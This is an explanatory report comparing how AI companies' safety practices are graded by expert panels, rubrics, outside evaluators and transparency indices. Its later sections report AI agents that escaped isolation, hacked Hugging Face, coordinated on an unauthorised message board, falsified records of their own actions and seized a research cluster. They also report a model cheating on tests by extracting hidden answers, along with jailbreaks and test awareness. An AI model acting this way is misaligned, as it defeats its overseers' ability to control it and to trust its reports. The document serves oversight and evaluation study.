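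Staff put each company's policy in a column, beside related passages from the EU's code of practice and from state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Five of the nine companies have a framework. The table shows two of the things a reviewer could compare: the harm a company aims to prevent and what it commits to do when a model becomes capable of causing that harm.

| Company | Harm to prevent | What a threshold triggers | Grade |
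|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Safeguards that differ by risk, with thresholds mostly in words | B- |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards at the "High" level, a halt to development at "Critical" | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm, with no figure | A security level for each dangerous capability | C |
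| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, with no figure | Safeguards for each type of risk, with some test scores as thresholds for cyberattacks | C- |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Nothing specific, although some thresholds are numerical | D |

The figures in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework closely match the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law. Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something much worse, such as a threat to human existence.

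SaferAI's approach explains why xAI did badly despite setting numerical limits. SaferAI looks for a risk indicator, which shows when a danger is near, paired with a control indicator, which shows whether the matching safeguard works. The two should form an "if-then" rule. Google DeepMind comes close to this when it ties an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research to a particular level of protection against model theft. xAI has a numerical limit for loss of control, but its framework doesn't say which safeguard follows when a model exceeds it. A reviewer called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding". That is a fair reason for a low grade, since a limit is of little use in an emergency if exceeding it doesn't trigger a safeguard.

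The reviewers also faulted the better frameworks. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety group, and Google DeepMind has no clear decision-maker and no audit. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause on its own had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade in this domain rose from C+ in December to B- in July. Some or all of the reviewers may have given more weight to its detailed risk tiers and its provisions for outside review. Because only the average grade is available, readers cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed about how much the retreat mattered.

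The other four companies have no framework to grade. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- because, according to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. That may be sensible, but a scorer who graded only published frameworks would have given all four companies the same mark.

### Nobody knows how far the reviewers agree

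The Future of Life Institute publishes average grades but, unlike the Stanford team, does not report how often its reviewers agreed. An average of C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half gave an F.

The published comments suggest that reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others counted the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers modestly in the companies' favor. All three companies received an F, so the stricter view of giving no credit for missing evidence seems to have prevailed, though perhaps not by much.

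xAI offers a rough test of consistency. Its framework dates from August 2025, so the panels of December 2025 and July 2026 graded the same document. It got a D+ the first time and a D the second. The score may have slipped just below a boundary, or the reviewers may now expect more from a framework. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford had also joined the panel in the meantime. One grade proves little, but it shows that a company's grade can change when the document hasn't.

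Publishing anonymous individual grades, or even just the highest and lowest grade in each domain, would settle much of this. Confidentiality may help, because academics who study AI often need companies' models or cooperation and may grade more frankly if nobody knows which grades they gave. But publishing the range wouldn't identify anyone.

Even close agreement among the reviewers would not show that the grades were right. All seven read the same evidence, and the institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. If a company overstates how carefully it tested a model, every reviewer may make the same mistake. The institute's summaries can also leave things out. The institute found that no company had run a human uplift trial, an experiment on whether a model helps people cause harm, on the model under review. But Google's entry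 in the evidence sheet mentions early results from an outside laboratory's uplift trial, taken from a report on the previous Gemini model. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the summary could think Google's models had never been tested this way.

### A campaigning organiser and its panel

The Future of Life Institute openly advocates tighter control of AI. Its two-page summary describes the index as a way of creating "reputational pressure" on companies. Its newsletter *Wrapping up 2025* presents the December scorecard just before criticizing a White House order against state AI laws as "legally dubious". A company with a poor grade could reasonably ask whether the index is an assessment or a form of lobbying.

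In response to the charge that campaigners are grading the companies, the institute says that an independent panel sets the grades. It selected the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and they volunteered their time. This is a good answer about the grading itself, but the institute still chooses the companies, domains, evidence and reviewers, and writes up the findings.

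Two of the ten indicators for information sharing measure how a company responded to the institute's own projects. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed a statement, organised by the institute in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Reviewers can ignore both indicators, so the effect on any grade is probably small. Still, a monitor shouldn't treat support for its own campaign as evidence of good conduct, and the index would lose very little by dropping the second indicator.

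Six of the seven reviewers are academics: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China, and Trager. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. None of their biographies lists a post at a company in the index, so the panel is more clearly separate from industry than the AI Index's steering committee is.

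Reviewers who are separate from industry can still have strong views about AI. Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. On the Future of Life Institute's web page, beside the grades, he calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous", and Russell accuses them of planning to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. None of the reviewers' biographies suggests that they doubt advanced AI could be catastrophic. A reviewer who did might have given the companies much better grades for existential safety, or refused to grade a danger they considered imaginary.

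The reviewers don't all agree, though. One complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and overlook deaths that are already happening. Another doubted that making models obedient is an adequate safety strategy, since some of the worst harms so far came from chatbots that were too accommodating. Zeng has knowledge of China that the others may lack, but he also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing and works under the government that regulates three of the companies. The Future of Life Institute added notes on Chinese law to the evidence so that the other reviewers would not mistake legal differences for a lack of effort.

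These limitations don't make the grades wrong. The reviewers know the subject well, and anyone can read the evidence they saw. The index is best read as the view of experts who were already worried about advanced AI. Its domain grades and comments are more useful than the overall letter grade.

### Scoring against published criteria

Another method is to write the criteria first, then score every company against them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues did this for the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards. They turned the commitments into a rubric, a list of what a company must do to earn each point, and scored the companies on their publicly known conduct.

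OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the six members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

Unlike the panel's grades, the rubric's scores are based on promises the companies made themselves, so the companies can't dismiss the standard as campaigners' demands. A reader who doubts a score can also look up each criterion and check the evidence.

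Fixed criteria still require judgement. Wang and colleagues complain that the commitments are often vague about what a company must do to keep them. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide, and that decision affects every company's score. They also found that much of what companies had done remained highly uncertain more than two years later, because the White House set up no way to monitor the promises or tell the public about them. It is therefore unclear whether Apple broke most of its commitments or kept more of them without disclosing it.

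The two methods can give the same company very different marks. Meta scored at least 60% on its promises but got a D+ from the panel, and OpenAI scored 83% but got a C. The studies cover different years, but the marks differ mainly because the standards do. The rubric measures whether a company did what it had promised, while the panel judges whether its practices are good enough for the danger, and a company that keeps a modest promise can still be unprepared.

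A panel's judgement is more useful than a rubric when a company's policy sounds stronger than it is. A rubric that gives a point for having numerical thresholds would reward xAI, but the panel could see that xAI's thresholds weren't tied to any action. A rubric can test for this too, as SaferAI's "if-then" pairs do, but only if somebody has thought to include it. Rubrics are much better for tracking change. If a company's score falls, a reader can find the criterion it no longer meets, whereas a fall in a panel's average may come from a change in the company, the reviewers or the rounding.

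SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, the same month the index came out. The two share indicators and some of their evidence, so their agreement about a company is weaker support than agreement between independent ratings would be. The Future of Life Institute also takes much of its evidence on companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch, a tracker run by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. An omission in a shared source can affect several ratings.

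### Why openness and safety can rank differently

Eight companies are in both the AI Safety Index and the latest Stanford transparency index. They rank in a broadly similar order, with Anthropic first in both. DeepSeek's rank differs the most, at fourth of the eight on disclosure and seventh on safety. The company earned its disclosure points largely by explaining how it built its model, which the safety panel had no reason to reward. The panel wanted a safety framework and tests for dangerous capabilities, and DeepSeek had published neither.

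Disclosure can lower a safety grade. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute when its outside testing took place relative to internal use of the model, and it revealed that testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. Companies that did not disclose their timing avoided that criticism. In a transparency index, by contrast, a clear answer earns the point whether the practice it describes is good or bad.

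Companies that disclose little about their safety work usually get lower grades, because a panel can hardly give credit for work it cannot see. Alibaba Cloud got an F for risk assessment, where reviewers depend on the company's account of its own tests, but a C- for current harms, where outsiders had run safety benchmarks on its models. The company may test for dangerous capabilities without publishing the results, or it may not test at all. The institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. An F of this kind shows that the public has no evidence of safety work. That is a serious criticism of the company, but it does not prove that its models are more dangerous.

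Good documents don't guarantee good conduct. Reviewers gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality, but they lowered the company's governance grade because it had enforced an agreement that barred a critic from speaking against it. A disclosure index would have covered only the policy.

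## What can outside evaluators learn when a company grants access?

An evaluator inside a company can ask to see the results of unpublished safety tests, unlike a panel that reads public documents. Companies now let a few outsiders in, but the companies decide how much access to give them.

### From a customer's account to an employee's

| What the company provides | What an evaluator can conclude | What stays open |
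|---|---|---|
| A public account or API | The product can do something, or sometimes misbehaves | What it would do without its filters |
| An early model, or one without safeguards | Roughly how capable the model is before the public gets it | Whether the released version is properly protected |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working on a problem | Whether its reasoning mentions being tested or breaking a rule | Whether the text covers everything that shaped the answer |
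| Internal documents and staff interviews | Whether the company's case for safety holds together | Whether the company picked the favourable documents |
| Internal logs, training data and free contact with staff | What models did inside the company, and whether its monitoring would catch them | Whatever the company put off limits or failed to record |

A tester with an ordinary account can prove that a product does something dangerous by getting it to do so once. A failed attempt proves much less, because a filter may have blocked it or the tester may have prompted the product poorly. Companies therefore sometimes give evaluators a version without safeguards. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with access to the final model, a "railfree" version of it, and the raw reasoning traces.

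Evaluators given early access may not get to test the version that people end up using. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so it could not confirm OpenAI's claim. Testing with lowered safeguards is also risky. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a cyber test.

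Reasoning traces can help an evaluator distinguish a mistake from a deliberate shortcut. METR found that Sol often reasoned about the test environment itself, a sign of the test awareness that the International AI Safety Report warns about. The traces are much less useful if a developer trains the model to make its reasoning look innocent. METR credits OpenAI with not doing this, but nobody could confirm that from the finished model alone.

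Documents and interviews let an evaluator examine the company's argument as well as its model. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage by its own models, Anthropic provided existing internal papers, written answers and interviews with key employees. For the later assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of the company's report. Evaluators with such access can still disagree with the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's section on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

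METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four companies in one month, with access to their most capable internal models. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about their use of AI. In a progress report for its supporters, METR (2026) writes that this breadth and depth let it put a bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR had an interest in telling its supporters this, but the reasoning is sound, since companies use some models only internally.

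Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make such differences visible. The levels range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. No evaluation described here comes close to the top level.

### What evaluators agree to in return

Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, and the terms for publication vary widely. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential material, and that it did not change any conclusions or soften any wording as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR says it had accepted the same approval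 terms for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

According to METR (2026), the companies in the Frontier Risk Report could decide only which non-public evidence appeared. This is narrower than a right to approve the whole text, which lets a company delay or prevent publication without giving a reason. The difference matters most when a finding is bad for the company.

Evaluators also have little time, often only days. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged in July that an independent inquiry into why a model misbehaved could take weeks or months.

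Researchers without a contract have only the companies' terms of service to go by. In March 2024, researchers requested a legal safe harbour, which would protect people from being sued if they follow rules for reporting what they find, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension, the more common threat. Some companies had already made such promises to people who report security flaws, but research on bias, privacy or dangerous advice often fell outside them.

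In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' main difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. A researcher who loses an account for asking questions the company dislikes therefore has little legal remedy, and the company doesn't have to explain the closure.

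### The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No authority ordered an independent inquiry, but outsiders were asking for answers. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, posted a 13-point list of matters to explore, Fortune (2026) reported. On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation, and Greenblatt joined two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, to carry it out.

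METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms in unusual detail. The investigators could answer seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI had requested one of these questions, whether the test itself had contributed, and it limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded questions that anyone judging whether the behaviour could recur would need answered: how training had produced it, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate.

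OpenAI planned a two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and part of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They asked for more and received about 200 additional transcripts and all 1.2 million entries from the board, most of which were file fragments.

On a second visit, they checked whether OpenAI's selection was complete. They randomly sampled 100 messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each of those 15. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts that it had picked with a simple text search. This time, they traced 93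 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and found the likely author of another six.

That check is probably the best part of the inquiry. Without it, METR would have described the incident using a minority of the evidence. The check exposed an incomplete selection, but both sets of records came from OpenAI, so the method would not have shown if a company had removed the same agents from both.

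The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) came out on the same day. It names agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. METR puts more weight on the agents' apparent desire to learn how the scoring software worked, which seemed to be their main motive, since many could already produce the right answer but expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI describes this motive too, so the two accounts differ only in emphasis. METR also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had successfully falsified part of the record of their own actions. These cases were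 small experiments, but they are a warning to any company that relies on such records to supervise its agents.

OpenAI's account covers matters that METR was not allowed to investigate. OpenAI reports that unauthorised communication between agents became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, that an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, and that the agents later gained control of one of its research clusters by 19 July. METR did not see this account before publication and did not try to confirm it. These claims are therefore OpenAI's disclosures, whereas METR based its main findings on records that its own staff analysed.

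Even those findings have weak points. The investigators could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI told them the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw nothing to suggest otherwise.

The three investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and only six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. Sol had taken part in the attack it was helping to investigate. METR reports that Sol made errors, often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and may have misled the investigators without their noticing.

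OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the inquiry's broad scope and terms. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions except where noted in the text. METR also changed the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Concern for its relations with companies influenced the drafting, as it did with the Frontier Risk Report, though METR stands by its findings.

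### One model, three measurements

Good access doesn't guarantee a firm number either. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR calculates the time horizon by fitting a curve that relates success to task length and finding where it crosses 50%.

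Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts, and the decision mattered more than anything else:

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
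|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for a different skill. Leaving out these attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most, which is why the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work.

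METR had the reasoning traces and the unguarded model, but could not determine from them which rule was right. It regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores, that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI, the company under evaluation, supplied those other scores.

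METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect and report such crude misbehaviour, it would probably notice worse. By the same reasoning, a later model that seems better behaved could be more worrying, because it may have learned to avoid detection. METR writes that a test shortly before release cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one whose problems are well hidden, and that doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

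Other evaluators have similar doubts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of a test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from a single model to many interacting agents adds sources of variation, and called the result "a mess".

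### Who paid for FrontierMath

A company can also gain influence over a test before anyone runs it. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, without saying that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch acknowledged the funding in a revised version of its paper on 20 December, the same day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, compared with around 2% for earlier models. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's funding.

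In January 2025, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu admitted on LessWrong that Epoch AI had made a mistake in not being more open about OpenAI's role in the FrontierMath benchmark. The contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing that role until around the launch of o3, and he wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, but outsiders had no way to check whether it complied.

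Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors from the start about funding and access to their work. It also said that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to another 50. If a model did much worse on the withheld set, that would suggest it may have learned the other answers in training. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 itself and got about 10%. OpenAI's 25% could still be accurate, because the company had tested an earlier version with more computing power. But the difference shows why a score from the company that paid for a test needs an outside check.

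An evaluator can also hide its questions from the company, so that the company can't train its model on them. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes confidential tests that use secure computation, and quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The method doesn't settle who pays for the test.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

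In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise on 12 September. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. These ties are hard to reconcile with two standards for evaluators. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.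 Anthropic's own criteria seem similar. Evaluators should not, for example, hold shares or receive funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. These terms are clearly better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol. They followed difficult talks in which both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication.

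Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR. It plans three tiers, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is currently in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI took longer and offered less. In October, it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders, and interviews reveal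 little if employees fear the consequences.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI gives them what it thinks each evaluation needs, which can include source code, training data, early model versions and conversations with researchers. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Judging by the published terms, he is right. Evaluators who receive only selected material will probably miss problems that an employee could come across but nobody thought to include in the scope of an evaluation.

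Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can remove confidential information but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. If the four months began with the signing, they end in mid-March 2027.

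OpenAI and Anthropic can probably each end their arrangements at any time. Their promises and the White House accord are voluntary, and no federal law requires such access. Apollo's stay at OpenAI will expire on its own, and OpenAI will decide whether to offer another. The terms that Reuters reports for METR at Anthropic include no minimum period. A contract could require notice, but METR would have to enforce it against a company whose cooperation it needs for its next evaluation. But METR has the right to contest redactions in public, so Anthropic could hardly remove it during a dispute without people asking why.

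## Do published scores lead companies to disclose more?

Most disclosure is voluntary, like the access that Anthropic and OpenAI now give evaluators. Monitors publish scores in the hope of putting pressure on companies that stay silent. The first Foundation Model Transparency Index appeared in October 2023, with Amazon last at 12 points out of 100. Rishi Bommasani of the index team hoped the comparison would motivate companies to improve, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Results since then have been mixed. Companies disclosed much more when the team asked them for reports in 2024, but most of the companies it scored again in 2025 got lower scores. The two that improved had commercial reasons to be open.

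### The rise to 58

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. The index team kept the same 100 indicators but changed how it collected the information. In 2023, team members searched for public information themselves. In 2024, they asked companies to write reports, which could include facts the companies had never published. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 14 participating companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average, which added 14.2 points to the average score. About two-thirds of the rise therefore came from facts that companies released during the process. The rest may reflect newer models, a different set of companies, and companies' better knowledge of their own documents.

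For three companies, the team scored the same model both times. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75 for Jurassic-2, Meta from 54 to 60 for Llama 2, and OpenAI from 48 to 49 for GPT-4. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-written text because it wasn't accurate enough. AI21 Labs had been near the bottom of the first ranking and OpenAI near the top, so the two companies may have faced very different pressure to respond.

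Some of the new disclosures contained little information. Three of the 14 companies earned points on data labour, the work of preparing training data, by stating that they used no outside workers. Without those three, the average score on these questions falls from 50% to 36%. Only one company that used outside workers, Stability AI, disclosed their pay. The new information on compute was more substantial, and the average score in that area rose from 17% to 51%. Writer, for example, reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity.

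The six companies that were new to the 2024 edition averaged 57.5 points, only about one point less than the eight that the team had scored before. This suggests that an earlier public score made little difference once the team asked every company for a report, and that the direct request mattered more than the ranking. The evidence is weak, because the newcomers could read the first edition before writing their reports. Three of the six also had open models, which usually score higher, compared with three of the eight returning companies.

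### Taking the fall apart

Stanford CRFM reports that the average score fell by 17 points in 2025. Most of that fall came from a change in which companies the index scored. The five that left (Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI, and the group of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow) had averaged 62.6 points in 2024. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

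Nine companies are in both editions. The table shows their scores, some of which follow by arithmetic from the changes that the team reports.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
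| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of these nine | | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |

The companies that left had raised the 2024 average by 2.6 points, and the newcomers lowered the 2025 average by 8.5. Together, these changes in membership account for 11.1 points of the 17.2-point fall. The remaining 6.1 points come from a fall in the average score of the nine companies that stayed.

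Even that smaller fall includes two companies, Anthropic and Mistral, that wrote their own reports in 2024 but had them written by the team in 2025. The other seven wrote their own reports both times, and their average fell by less than two points, from 56.0 to 54.1. Large gains at IBM and Writer offset losses at the other five, so some companies' scores changed much more than the average did.

The questions also changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, and the team made several others stricter, which would lower scores even if companies disclosed as much as before. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as accepting a company's statement that its cloud supplier holds the missing figure. To find out how much of the six-point fall comes from the new questions, someone would have to rescore the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules.

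A company can also look less open because the team scored a different kind of model. Mistral's 2024 score was for Mistral 7B, which has open weights, while its 2025 score was for the closed Medium 3. Companies chose their own flagship models in 2024, and Microsoft chose Phi-2, a small open model. Bommasani and colleagues warned that a company might pick its most transparent model to raise its score.

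Six companies have been in all three editions. Their average score rose from 35.8 in 2023 to 53.8 in 2024, then fell to 43.0 in 2025, so they kept some of the 2024 gains. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

Participation fell more clearly than disclosure did. Fourteen companies wrote reports in 2024 and seven in 2025, although the team contacted more companies the second time. All seven had written one before, so the team recruited no new companies. Wan and colleagues report some of the reasons companies gave for declining. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers, although the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

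### What companies stopped disclosing

Individual answers are better evidence than the averages that companies have reduced their disclosure. In examples from Wan and colleagues, companies disclosed less about their 2025 models than about earlier ones.

| Company | Information | Answer in 2024 | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of the training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | None |
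| OpenAI | Compute provider | Microsoft Azure | None |
| Amazon | How it handles new versions | Numbered versions, with notice and time to switch | Protocol not public, though each model has a "lifecycle stage" |
| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 A100 chips | 7.38 million hours on H100 chips, with no number of chips |

OpenAI's silence about its compute provider is hard to justify, since nine of the 13 companies named theirs in 2025. Meta's case is less clear. The team treats it as a partial withdrawal because Meta didn't give the number of chips, but chip-hours are more useful to an outsider estimating training compute.

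OpenAI also disclosed less about how it enforces its rules for users. For the 2024 edition, it could cite the GPT-4 system card, which describes software that flags misuse, staff who review cases, and penalties ranging from a warning to a ban. The system card for o3 contains little more than a statement that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may break the rules. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 listed the kinds of behaviour the company restricted in the model. Meta published neither a technical report nor a similar list for Llama 4.

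AI21 Labs withdrew its figures for training compute, energy and carbon emissions, although it wrote its own report and still came third. Bommasani and colleagues give its 2024 emissions as 200 to 300 tonnes, so the "2 – 300" that Wan and colleagues print is probably a copying error. When asked about environmental impact in 2025, the company referred to its cloud suppliers' sustainability programmes. Its answer about hardware also became vaguer, changing from 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 Google TPU chips to a total of "about 1,500 processors".

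These companies stopped disclosing facts about newer models that they had published, and left available, for older ones. Wan and colleagues connect this change to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why IBM and Writer disclosed more.

### Companies' reasons for silence

In 2025, companies often said they would not answer a question, instead of leaving it blank as they had before. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google for 30. Anthropic gave the same reason for each of 27 indicators, "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". An explicit refusal is a little more useful than a blank because it shows that the company considered the question, but repeating the same reason for 27 indicators explains very little.

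Google argued more specifically that publishing a model's training compute, together with its parameter count and a summary of its data, could help others "triangulate" its methods. This argument has some merit, because a rival who knows any two of a model's training compute, active parameters and training tokens can estimate the third. Google could still publish a rounded figure for compute alone, which would reveal much less.

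Google also said that exact figures could create security risks by making its models easier to reverse-engineer, and that details about training data could help someone plant harmful material in it. But Google and Anthropic both answered a question about how they prevent theft of their models' weights, which sounds more sensitive. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 disclosed their measures. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues say that some of these disclosures were new and resulted from the index. This is one of the clearer signs that the index has an effect. The disclosures also show that companies can say something useful about security without giving attackers much help.

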